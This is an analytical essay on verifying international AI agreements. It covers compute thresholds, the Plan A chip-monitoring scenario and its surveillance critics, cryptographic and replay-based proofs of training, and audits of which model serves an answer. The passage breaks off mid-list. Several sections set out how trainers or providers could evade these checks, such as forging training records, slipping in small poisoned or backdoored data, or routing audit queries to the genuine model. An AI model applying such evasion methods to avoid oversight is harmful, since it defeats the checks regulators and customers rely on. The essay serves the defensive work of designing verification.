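In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected a government's judgement of how much uncertainty it could accept. Neither came from a technical expert, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the defence site War on the Rocks. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which would have required intrusive verification.

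Statistics could not have settled the matter, because a president would still have had to judge what chance of detection was enough. Suppose seismographs record 50 ambiguous events in a year and ten of them are secret tests. Inspectors who choose events at random have about a 50% chance of visiting at least one test if they make three inspections, and 81% if they make seven. If only one event is a test, the chances fall to 6% and 14%.

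Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers a hypothetical treaty under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain amount of computation before it starts. Daley argues that three familiar problems of arms control would make one another worse:

1. Inspection exposes secrets. The evidence that a data centre obeyed the limit may also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, or which sites do military work.
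2. Better analysis helps spies as well as inspectors. Software that finds a forbidden run in the records may also be able to work out a laboratory's schedule from them, and a rival can store the records until it has better software.
3. Opponents of a treaty can exploit whatever doubt remains. In the test-ban debate they emphasised that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction.

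Better analysis of verification data can make agreement harder to reach. Suppose the treaty gives a joint inspectorate each data centre's monthly total of chip use. China discovers that American analysts have combined these totals with satellite images to work out when a laboratory starts its largest runs, so it agrees to supply only quarterly totals. American opponents of the treaty point out that a short forbidden run would be harder to see in quarterly totals, and their government demands weekly logs, which would reveal more than the monthly totals did.

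Daley does not show that this cycle would continue indefinitely. The two sides could settle if each new demand were half as large as the one before, but not if each were 10% larger, and Daley offers no evidence about which is more likely. Rivals have also accepted intrusive inspections before, under the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted for decades. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes the suspension of the last treaty to tensions over Ukraine. But data centres are harder to inspect than missile silos, because a data centre may serve researchers, paying customers and an intelligence agency at the same time.

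The cycle would not start if inspectors could confirm compliance and learn nothing else. Daley uses "filterability" for a weaker version of this, in which the monitoring system separates the evidence of compliance from everything else and the inspected party can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design with a similar aim, in which confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even in encrypted form. Daley accepts that a zero-knowledge proof can limit what one exchange reveals, but regards filterability against a hostile state as a conjecture. Even a series of bare confirmations could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments.

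Governments could also agree in advance on how to handle doubt. Daley wants joint tests of what each tool detects and leaks, before negotiating positions harden. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement will quickly collapse if the verifier treats every technical bug as a deliberate violation. It recommends testing for typical false alarms and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

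None of this helps if one country expects a lead in AI to be permanent and decisive, because that country would gain more from secrecy than from mutual warning. Daley's argument is much weaker against audits within a single country, where a legislature can compel a company to hand over records.

### Computation as a measure of danger

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, rejects the comparison with arms control. Arms-control treaties count and cap weapons, but the institute argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that countries compete over its inputs, such as chips, factories, talent and energy.

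Regulators cannot count AI systems as they would warheads, so they often count the operations used in training. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that this number is a poor guide to danger. The EU's AI Act singles out models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a 2023 American executive order, which President Trump later revoked, used 10²⁶. Hooker found no justification for either figure in the policies themselves. Small models were also overtaking much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. Hooker attributed much of the recent progress to better data and training methods, which a count of operations does not capture. Hooker also argued that the rules left loopholes because they did not define precisely what to count.

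A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For a model with 300 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that is

6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁵

which is above the EU's threshold. A model a tenth of the size, trained on as many tokens, needs only 1.8 × 10²⁴. If the developer distilled it from the large model, it may have many of the same abilities. Unless the rules also count the large model's computation, a verifier could confirm the small model's total exactly and the regulator would still have no reason to look at it. Fine-tuning is even harder to catch this way, since it typically needs less than 1% of the computation of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

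Defenders of thresholds reply that thresholds only select which models to examine. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call them one tool among many and want research on combining them with capability tests or user counts. The consequences of crossing a threshold also matter. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if a developer only has to register, a badly placed threshold causes some unnecessary paperwork. Restrictions on deployment would need a careful comparison of drawbacks and benefits.

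This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, but it doesn't address the complaint that they miss dangerous ones, which nobody will then examine. A lower threshold would miss fewer dangerous models, but regulators may struggle to examine all the models above even the present thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶.

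Hooker proposed a threshold that moves each year to cover a fixed percentage of new models, along with a risk index that combines several measures. A moving threshold would keep the work manageable, but a model could drop out of scope because its competitors had grown, without becoming safer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out that if the threshold also counted the computation used for inference, whether a model exceeded it would depend on how people used the model.

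Daley still supports monitoring training computation in the near term. A large training run needs so many chips and so much power that it produces evidence before the model is finished. Training computation is therefore a reasonable trigger for registration and closer study, but it is a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

### Plan A and the charge of surveillance

Another worry is that a verification system broad enough to cover whole countries would work too well. The dispute over this concerns *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo leads. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

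Under the plan, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips. They would also locate an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, using customer records and the fact that large data centres are hard to hide. Almost all these chips would go to licensed data centres that both countries' auditors could inspect, and each country would eventually be able to halt the other's. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that the plan would add only perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre and would not require a global regulator, since each country would regulate its own companies.

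Séb Krier, a former UK government employee, argues that the system could detect a state that broke the deal but not one that abused the monitoring. He also argues that, historically, the machinery of the state has enabled more horrors than commerce has. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes him at length.

The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* is more specific. The plan relies on taps in data centres' optical cables. The essay argues that these would make it technically trivial for a government to read almost anything people send to an AI, including business plans and political strategy. The plan does allow some inference with no record of users' requests, but the amount is tiny. By the essay's account, the plan would allow the equivalent of up to:

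- 100,000 H100 chips with a guarantee that nobody keeps the data;
- 100 million with only a probabilistic guarantee;
- 100 billion with none.

At those limits, the full guarantee would cover about one millionth of the computing power. The plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, so people could not avoid the monitoring by running one at home.

Alexander, who helped write Plan A, replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The post compares the chip rules with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Those rules require factories and pharmacies to register with the government and submit to inspections, and most people hardly notice. Alexander expects the plan to raise chip prices by a few percent and make the chip industry one of the more annoying industries to work in. The plan would exempt phones and laptops, because training one frontier model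 on them would take an estimated 5–10% of all those in the world. Alexander concedes that the ban on new open-weight models is a real loss of freedom.

The comparison is convincing for chip factories and large buyers but much less so for inference. Even the rules for medicines create records about individuals, since pharmacies enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. A government that could read people's conversations with AI would learn far more about them than which medicines they take.

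The plan responds to Krier that the American government can already see what happens in its data centres if it wants to, and that the taps would spread this power to the public and other countries. This is a fair point about training, but people would not want the public or a foreign government to see their private conversations.

In reply to the essay, one of the plan's authors says it would still work without the open-weight ban and with far more private inference. If so, the worst of the surveillance is not essential to the deal. The essay's remaining objection is that governments might install the taps and then drop the privacy rules, since nothing in the plan holds them to those rules. The author accepts that this could happen but thinks the alternatives are no better. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which earlier supported regulating chips, also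 warned about centralised control and suggested limiting such measures to AI chips to reduce the effect on consumers.

The essay also criticizes the plan for explaining in detail how each country could watch and cripple the other's computing, but not how they would decide what to forbid. In one episode of the scenario, the American and Chinese presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree to a ban. Under nuclear deterrence, radar can at least show whether anyone has launched a missile, but experts may disagree about whether a new training method is dangerous.

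The Plan A team's own estimates suggest that politics is the greater risk. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* estimates about a 10% chance that a secret project would build AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected, and about a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or badly degrade by then. The 10% figure is a best guess, and *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about secret projects and differing intuitions within the team.

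### Beijing's and Washington's doubts

In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, confirmed that the Trump administration's AI action plan included location tracking for chips. The Spokesman-Review reported that the plan had provoked a backlash in Beijing, which has complained for years about American surveillance. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* reports that China also rebuked Nvidia that year after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely.

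The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, replies that the checks could not switch a chip off or show what it was computing. The usual method is to time a signed reply from the chip. Nothing travels faster than light, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply 10 milliseconds after sending its request, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

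This describes what the software would do if it worked as claimed, and China worries that it might not. China has some reason for suspicion, since the same technology would help the United States enforce its export controls. Fudan University in Shanghai has published an account of one such control, which the US Commerce Department considered and then withdrew. It would have made export licences depend on how much computing power a company wanted to acquire. Plan A itself includes a remote off-switch, though both countries would control it. China would probably accept monitoring devices more readily if they sat outside the chips and its own engineers could take them apart.

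Free Times reports, without naming an official, that the US government considers verification tools too immature to support an international treaty. Baker and colleagues agree that chip-based checks are too immature to rely on against a determined state, but the government may also have other reasons for not wanting a treaty. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and has since warned that an American slowdown could give China the advantage. If the government does not want a treaty for reasons like these, better tools would not change its position.

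Some supporters of a treaty would start with cruder methods. *Article VII* of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence, requires owners to power off chips that inspectors cannot adequately verify, and inspectors to keep checking that they stay off. It also lets the treaty's agency restrict the connections between chips, to help distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training. These measures need little new technology, but they are expensive. Worse verification tools would leave more chips idle and make governments less likely to sign.

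### Facts in dispute

The two sides disagree about questions no experiment can settle, such as how much privacy a treaty is worth or how much doubt a president should accept. They also disagree about facts, including whether a developer could invent a false training record that passes re-runs and whether anyone can prove which model is answering the public. Daley's cycle depends on whether rivals can inspect each other's data centres without learning valuable secrets. The claim that the tools are immature depends partly on which ones people use outside demonstrations.

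## Can a false training record be detected?

Soon after Proof-of-Learning appeared, researchers showed that dishonest trainers could forge training records that passed its checks. Later methods catch most of the forgeries their designers have tried, at least when the verifier happens to examine the affected part of the run. But the designers tested these methods on models much smaller than today's largest, and a change confined to a short stretch of training can still go undetected.

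### What a model remembers of its training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for traces that training leaves in the checkpoints. A language model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text. Just after training on a text, the model predicts it slightly better than similar texts it has never seen, and this advantage then fades. The researchers define

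memorisation = average loss on unseen texts − loss on the text in question

If the average loss is 3.2 and the loss on one training text is 2.9, the memorisation of that text is 0.3. A developer who claims to have used the text between checkpoints 8 and 9 should show a jump in its memorisation at checkpoint 9. If there is none, the developer may have skipped the text or invented the checkpoint.

The researchers found this pattern in a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They also found it in the published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The pattern was clearer in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training. Testing 1% of the texts took about 1.3% of the computation used for training. This was enough to expose checkpoints that did not come from training, and to flag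 segments in which the trainer had skipped even a small share of the data. The verifier would then re-run the flagged segments to confirm.

The tests cannot find undeclared extra data, because the verifier does not know which texts to try. In the experiments, adding data to one segment did move the weights unusually far, which showed the verifier which segment to re-run. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection, so the method cannot yet detect backdoors or copyright violations. *OVIG* later measured how much goes undetected, using a simulated trainer that steered its updates towards chosen wrong answers in a model with four billion parameters. The trainer succeeded for 86% of the targets, both when nobody checked and when it had to pass a version of the memorisation test.

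Choi and colleagues also proposed deriving the starting weights and the order of the training data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one character in the dataset would change both, so a developer could not easily find a second, innocent dataset that fits the same checkpoints. Like Shavit's early commitment to the data, this method does not work for reinforcement learning.

### Why statistics were not enough

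SciCheck, which Nguyen and colleagues built for scientists who check one another's work, combines statistical comparison with re-running the training. The trainer publishes a plan, trains the model, and submits summary statistics of the gradients, the numbers that determine the size and direction of each update to each weight. The verifier trains a reference model on the same plan and compares its statistics with the trainer's. The two models' weights will differ because they start from different random values, but their statistics should be similar.

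In 2,700 training runs, the statistics revealed some kinds of tampering, but not when trainers had skipped part of the run and filled the gap with plausible figures. Given one such run and one honest run, the best detector picked the false one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

SciCheck therefore also requires commitments. The trainer divides the run into segments of 50 updates and, after each pass through the data, publishes a Merkle root of that pass's checkpoints. The verifier draws ten segments at random and re-runs them. These checks caught every run with tampered gradients or corrupted training data, because the tampering affected all the segments. Trainers who skipped 10% of the run passed 31–47% of the time, depending on the model type. Those who skipped 30% passed 2–4% of the time, and those who skipped half never passed. These rates roughly match the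 sampling formula, which predicts, for example, that ten draws will all miss a 10% gap about 35% of the time.

SciCheck rejected no honest runs for two of the three types of model, but it rejected 4.4% for the third, an image classifier. Re-runs of the classifier were noisy, and SciCheck sets its tolerance at ten times the largest error in the verifier's own re-runs. For one verifier the tolerance reached 0.84, so a re-run could differ from the recorded weights by up to 84% of the distance the weights had moved and still pass. One false record passed because the trainer had really performed 35 of the 50 updates in a segment, which kept the error at 0.58, below its verifier's tolerance of 0.65.

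The experiments were small, with no model larger than about 500,000 parameters. The researchers did not build the public ledger for the commitments or test forgers who adapt to the check. Verification also took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again. Most of that time was spent on the reference run, and re-running the ten segments took under 1.5 seconds. Since re-running alone was as accurate as the two methods together, a regulator could probably skip the full reference run and train only enough to calibrate the tolerance.

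### Telling tampering from rounding error

A more precise comparison would allow a smaller tolerance. Proof-of-Learning combines the differences between the recorded and re-run weights into one distance. If a model has 10,000 weights and rounding errors change each by 0.001, the distance is √(10,000 × 0.001²) = 0.1. Changing a single weight by 0.1 and leaving the others alone gives the same distance, although that weight has moved 100 times as far as rounding would move it.

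*OVIG* describes a protocol for customers who pay another company to fine-tune an open model. The protocol avoids this problem by using the whole spread of differences. The trainer commits to the weights and optimizer state at the end of every interval, and to the final model. A public random number then selects some intervals, and a committee re-runs them. For each interval, the committee calculates gradients on the same data at the recorded and re-run endpoints. It compares gradients because some steps in an update, such as limits on its size, can hide a deviation in the weights.

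To set the tolerance, the designers repeated honest training on ten Nvidia and AMD graphics chip models. They recorded the size of the differences at many percentiles and tripled these figures to leave a margin. The check rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps even without the margin. The highest rate with the margin was 1.1%, which occurred when the designers applied limits from one dataset to another.

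The check detected every shortcut the designers tried, such as skipping a tenth of each batch or secretly computing at lower precision. It also withstood an attacker who knew the limits and pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as they allowed. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, none of these attempts succeeded even with intervals of 2,000 updates, whereas the older distance check accepted all of them at the same intervals. In a separate test, the attacker changed all ten answers it targeted, but the model's accuracy in predicting the next token moved by only 0.024 percentage points, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed this.

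The designers estimate that verification would add 14.3% to the computation for a run of a million updates, if a committee of five checks 5% of the intervals. Nearly all of the added computation is the committee's work. Saving the weights every 2,000 updates instead of after each one cuts storage from 90.6 tebibytes to about 46 gibibytes. These figures are for training only 24.9 million of the model's four billion weights, so they give little indication of how much computation or storage it would take to check a full training run.

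The perfect detection rate applies only to intervals that the committee opens. If it opens 5% of them, a trainer who tampers with one interval has a 95% chance of escaping detection. The protocol relies on a deposit to deter this. In the example, the trainer must deposit about $493, or about $2,436 if the committee opens only 1% of the intervals. This may be enough to deter a contractor who wants to be paid for a small job, but not a state that wants a military advantage.

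### Checking updates as they happen

In Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* system, a program on the trainer's own machine writes a signed record of every update. Each record contains fingerprints of the weights before and after the update, and hashes of the optimizer state and the data. The program also immediately re-runs about 1% of the updates. It chooses them using secret material and what the trainer has just recorded, so the trainer cannot know in advance which updates it will check.

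The re-run uses the same compiled code on the same machine, so the tolerance only has to cover tiny rounding differences. The system slowed training by up to 19%, and it used at most 11% more memory on models of up to 2.02 billion parameters. In attack tests on a model with 100 million parameters, it detected inserted, removed or substituted data almost every time the amount was large enough to poison a model. A verifier can also check whether a particular text was in the declared data without seeing the rest.

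Liu and Sharma prove that every invalid update has some minimum chance of detection, so a record with many of them is less likely to pass. By their formulas, that minimum depends heavily on the kind of cheating. Training on undeclared data normally changes the optimizer state as well as the weights, which gives each such update at least a 1% chance of detection and a record with 300 of them at least about a 95% chance. The guarantee is much weaker if someone alters only a few weights in a way that leaves the fingerprint unchanged. The program would then have to re-run that update and happen to compare one of the altered weights. If the change affects 1,000 of two billion weights, the chance of this is about 1 in 200 million. In practice, a cheater may find it hard to make such a change. When the researchers tried to train the smaller model to behave differently without changing its fingerprint,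 the fingerprint check caught every attempt they report.

The proof assumes that the hashes and signatures are secure, that the starting weights contain no hidden information, and that a trainer gets only one attempt per registered run. It also assumes that a cryptographically secure mechanism authenticates the checking program. The fast version that the researchers measured instead uses an obfuscated program, which they assume the trainer cannot copy, alter or imitate. This assumption may be reasonable for a public leaderboard of academic models, one of their intended uses, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty because a state could assign a large team to reverse-engineer the program.

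### Fine-tuning at a company that keeps the weights secret

Customers who pay to fine-tune a proprietary model never see the weights, so they cannot re-run the training to check it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider re-runs parts of the job inside a trusted execution environment, which reports only the result to the customer.

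Large models do not fit into such an environment, so the system, AFTUNE, divides the job into blocks. A block might cover four neighbouring layers over 16 updates. During training, the provider stores the data that passes between blocks and sends the customer hashes of it. The customer later picks some blocks to check. For each one, the environment checks the stored data against the hashes, repeats the calculation, and accepts the block if the relative difference between the new and stored results is below a set limit. Adjacent blocks share their boundaries, so a provider cannot falsify one block without creating a mismatch inside it or at its edge.

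On Qwen3-14B, the largest model in the tests, this lengthened training by 11% with large blocks and 28% with small ones. Checking one block took between 30 seconds and two minutes. By comparison, training an image model entirely inside the protected environment took about 31 times as long as normal. Storage could be a problem, because even with large blocks the provider had to keep 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, which would come to about 87 terabytes for a million.

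Customers can check blocks at random, but choosing blocks to suit the threat works better. To look for poisoned data, for example, they can concentrate on the blocks where data enters the model. Jin and colleagues recommend checking only after training has finished, because a provider that watches the first checks may learn which blocks the customer tends to choose. The method assumes that the protected environment is secure even though the provider owns the machine.

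### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Each of these methods either reveals part of the training to somebody or relies on a protected program. Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid both. *zkDL* (2023) gave the first such proof for deep-learning training, for networks with tens of millions of parameters. A later system, VeriLoRA, takes about 250 seconds to prove one update to a small set of weights added to a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving 10,000 updates one after another would take about 29 days.

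*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes ways to combine the proofs for single updates into one certificate for a whole training run. It also describes a proof that takes less computation, which shows that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. The computation needed for that proof does not depend on the length of training, but the proof cannot show which data the developer used.

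In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a design for the largest training runs. Before training, the developer commits to its dataset, its starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. During the run it publishes hashes of intermediate results from every layer. Devices that belong to the auditor record hashes of the traffic between servers, so the developer cannot simply make up a consistent set of results. The design then calls for three kinds of proof:

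- **A genesis proof at the start.** The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer performs one complete update on them and proves that it followed the committed procedure.
- **Step proofs during or after the run.** The auditor names an update and some random entries in its intermediate results. The developer repeats the update on its own chips and proves that those entries are correct. With 4,605 entries, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of them is about 1 in 10²⁰.
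- **Proofs of policy claims.** The developer commits in advance to a limit, such as 10²⁵ operations. Each step proof adds to a running total, and the developer cannot produce a valid proof once the total exceeds the limit. Similar proofs could show that the run included no reinforcement learning, or that a public filter would flag only a small share of the data.

The tiny error rate in the step proofs applies only to the results the auditor examines, not to updates that nobody samples.

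Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have designed this system but not built it. They report that making training exactly repeatable slowed it by 1.6–8.2% for a model with seven billion parameters on eight chips, and they give some figures for the overhead of hashing. From these they estimate that the overhead of training a model with 405 billion parameters would be about 2–10%. They think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, and they list thirteen unsolved problems.

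The riskiest task is to prove that backpropagation, the calculation that produces the gradients, was done correctly for a network with at least a million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has done this, but they also cite zkDL and VeriLoRA, which seem to contradict the claim. They presumably mean that nobody has done it for the rounded arithmetic that chips perform, since zkDL and VeriLoRA first convert the model to a simpler kind of arithmetic.

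The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are both mixture-of-experts models, so the design would have to be extended considerably to cover the training that leading developers do now. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* favours examining the evidence on computers cut off from every network, and treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they mature.

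### How the methods compare

| Method | Largest model tested | Cost to the trainer | Cost of checking | Whom or what to trust | What the checker sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters; forgeries mainly on 124 million | Saving checkpoints and fixing the data order | About 1.3% of training, plus any re-runs | The verifier, to keep secrets | Data, code and checkpoints |
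| Nguyen and colleagues | 0.5 million | Saving and committing to checkpoints | 1.5–2.3 times retraining | The verifier | Gradient statistics and sampled segments |
| *OVIG* | 4 billion, mostly training 25 million of them | Small, plus a deposit | About 14% of training | Most of the committee, and the calibration | The starting model, all the data and sampled checkpoints |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Low; an ordinary processor is enough | The obfuscated program | Fingerprints, the starting state and the model under test |
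| Jin and colleagues | 14 billion | 11–28% more time on that model, and much storage | 30–122 seconds per block | The protected environment | Hashes and the verdict |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | None; designed for hundreds of billions | Estimated 2–10% | Estimated at under 1% of the training budget | The auditor's network devices and the proof software | The number of layers, the approximate size and the policy claims |

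A regulator with legal access to a company's data could start with the memorisation tests and re-run whatever looks suspicious. Rival states would need something closer to what the last row describes, which nobody has built.

### Does replay mean freezing the software?

Exact replay makes the verifier's decision simple, because a single different bit means something has changed. But the change may be innocent. To repeat a calculation bit for bit, the verifier needs the same training code, numerical libraries, compiler and communication software, and usually the same type of chip. If a developer trains a model in 2027 and inspectors arrive in 2029 with new chips and updated libraries, an honest record could fail. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep all the original software and hardware unchanged, and the inspectors would have to maintain a copy of the same setup.

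Exactness can also add overhead during training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that when developers split single layers across several chips, the settings that make communication repeatable reduce its bandwidth by 64–89%. They propose writing special software to avoid this. Another approach is to record how the original chips rounded their results, so that different chips can round the same way. *OVIG* calculates that this would need 4.75 times as much extra computation as its own method and about 1,149 times as much storage.

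Liu and Sharma avoid a long freeze by saving the compiled code and re-running updates immediately. An inspector who wanted to repeat the check in 2029 would still need the long freeze.

Methods that allow a tolerance can work across different hardware. *OVIG* tested nine combinations of three types of graphics chip for calibration and checking, and none led to a false rejection. But the verifier still needs software that performs the same declared procedure, and somebody has to recalibrate the limits after a large change to the model, the numerical software or the chips. Some of these methods also depend on exact replay in places. AFTUNE saves storage by keeping fewer checkpoints and recalculating the missing ones, which must match the committed hashes bit for bit. Where a layer cannot be repeated exactly, the provider has to store its state more often.

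The objection is therefore strongest against re-running old records, which Cankaya's proposal to keep every checkpoint for later inspection would require. It matters much less for checks during training or soon afterwards, while the original machines and software are still in use. The memorisation tests would also work later, on different software, because they only need to run the saved models on text, and small rounding differences should hardly affect the result.

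## Can anyone prove which model gave an answer?

Customers of commercial AI services have difficulty checking which model gave an answer because they usually get only text, whereas a training inspector gets checkpoints and data. With similar access, inference ought to be easier to check than training, since repeating an answer takes seconds of computation and repeating a stretch of training can take days.

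How much a customer can find out therefore depends mostly on the provider's cooperation. If the provider does nothing to help, an auditor can still study the text the service produces. If the provider discloses its random seeds, a trusted party who holds the weights can run the answer through the model again. The provider can also run the model on protected chips that sign each answer, or produce a cryptographic proof for it.

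Substitution happens, at least among cheap resellers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites measurements of unofficial resellers in which about 46% of services failed an identity test. One that advertised GPT-5 appeared to be running GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Reputable providers also make mistakes. *DiFR* describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks in 2025. It kept the software from choosing the most likely tokens, and Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions.

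### Testing the text alone

In the simplest test, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin call model equality testing, an auditor sends the same prompts to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the advertised model, then measures how similar the answers are, character by character or token by token. If the service is running the advertised model, its answers should resemble the trusted copy's about as closely as the trusted copy's answers resemble one another.

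A related test by Zhu and colleagues takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the trusted copy, then ranks the service's answer among them by probability. Over many prompts, a genuine service's ranks should spread evenly from top to bottom. Both tests need many samples, and *DiFR* notes that the ranking test could not reliably distinguish a model from a copy compressed to 8 bits per weight.

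IRIS, a method Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, uses more revealing prompts. The auditor asks the model for a coin flip, a random digit, a number in some range or a short random sequence. Language models are bad at being random, and their biases differ. One might favour the digit 7, for example, and another might avoid repeating itself.

Before approaching the suspect service, the auditor collects answers from the advertised model and from a library of likely substitutes. Software converts each answer into 179 numbers, such as how often each symbol appears and how long the repeated runs are. A classifier learns from these to estimate which model wrote an answer. The suspicion score of an answer y is

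s(y) = −log P(advertised model | y)

The score is about 0.1 if the classifier gives the advertised model a probability of 90%, and 2.3 if it gives 10%. The auditor averages the scores of several answers and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a level that genuine answers rarely reach.

Earlier methods fixed the number of queries by design, so an auditor could not know whether it was enough. IRIS sets the number with a small pilot on models whose identity the auditor knows. The pilot measures how often a batch of genuine answers looks more suspicious than a batch from a substitute. This error falls exponentially as the batches grow. Suppose it is 20% with one query, 8% with two and 3.2% with three. Each extra query multiplies the error by 0.4, so five queries would bring it below 1%. Extrapolating from such small batches tends to be too optimistic, so the method uses cautious estimates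 and plans for the substitute that is hardest to recognise. The auditor fixes the number before querying the suspect service, so they cannot keep adding queries until the result looks notable.

A provider that diverts only some requests is harder to catch, because most of its answers are genuine. For this case the auditor counts "tells", answers that the advertised model would rarely give. If the advertised model produces tells at rate α, the substitute produces them at rate q, and the provider diverts a share ε of requests, the overall rate is

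p = (1 − ε)α + εq

Suppose α is 1%, q is 60% and the provider diverts 30% of requests. Then 18.7% of answers are tells. An auditor who sends 30 queries and raises an alarm at two or more tells would catch this provider 98% of the time and wrongly accuse an honest one 3.6% of the time. If the provider diverts only 2% of requests, the same test catches it 14% of the time. An auditor who knows α and q can also estimate the share of requests diverted by solving the equation for ε.

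In tests on Qwen3 models of different sizes, the score ranked a substitute as more suspicious than the genuine model 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also tested 17 commercial models on the marketplace OpenRouter. When they diverted 30% of requests to a substitute, the audit detected it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms 1.7% of the time. It estimated the diverted share to within four percentage points if the substitute was in the library. The 85% makes the method look better than it is, because it covers only pairs of models whose random strings differ enough to tell apart, and an auditor cannot choose the substitute. Setting the number of queries separately for each pair met the accuracy target for 87% of Qwen3 pairs, compared with 73% under a fixed rule with the same total number of queries.

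The researchers then compared live providers that offered the same model. The audit flagged 14 of 15 pairs, and they attribute the differences to compression and different low-level software. Because the audit is so sensitive, a difference in the text is poor evidence of fraud. Providers that believe they are serving the advertised model may still fail the test, so a contract would have to define which differences matter.

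Text tests have other weaknesses against a provider that expects them. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that someone can fine-tune a weak model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. They included adversarial services in their experiments, but requests for random digits look nothing like normal traffic, so a provider could in principle send them all to the genuine model. Zhang and colleagues also leave out changes in temperature or in how long a model reasons, because a provider that charges by the token gains nothing from them, but one that charges a flat monthly fee would save money by shortening the reasoning.

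The auditor also needs a genuine copy of the model for comparison. For a closed model, the developer's own service may be the only source. In that case, an auditor can check whether a reseller's GPT matches the one OpenAI serves, but has no independent copy to check OpenAI's version against.

### Running the answer again

Someone who holds the weights can do much better. The shared-seed method in *DiFR* relies on how serving software usually picks a token. The model gives every candidate a score. The software adds random noise, which the seed determines, and takes the candidate with the highest total:

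total = score + temperature × noise

A checker with the same seed gets the same noise, so only the model's scores can differ. The checker feeds the prompt and the finished answer into the model together, which is typically three to five times faster than generating the answer again one token at a time, because the chips can process many tokens at once. At each position, it measures how far the provider's token falls short of the token it would have picked.

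Suppose the checker's totals are 5.40 for "river", 5.35 for "stream" and 1.20 for "banana". If the provider wrote "stream", the shortfall from the highest total is 0.05, which rounding could explain, but the shortfall of 4.20 for "banana" is too large for that. The checker averages the shortfalls over many tokens, capping large values so that a single outlier cannot dominate the average. This version of the method is called Token-DiFR. It adds no overhead for the provider, because the checker uses the answer itself as evidence.

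The researchers tested it on three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They used 2,000 chat prompts and nine configurations of each model, and collected about a million tokens per configuration. One configuration was the reference. Four were honest but noisy: they ran the same model on different graphics chips, split it across four chips, or used other serving software. The remaining four each had one thing wrong:

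- weights compressed to 4 bits;
- lower precision in the cache where the model keeps its calculations on earlier tokens;
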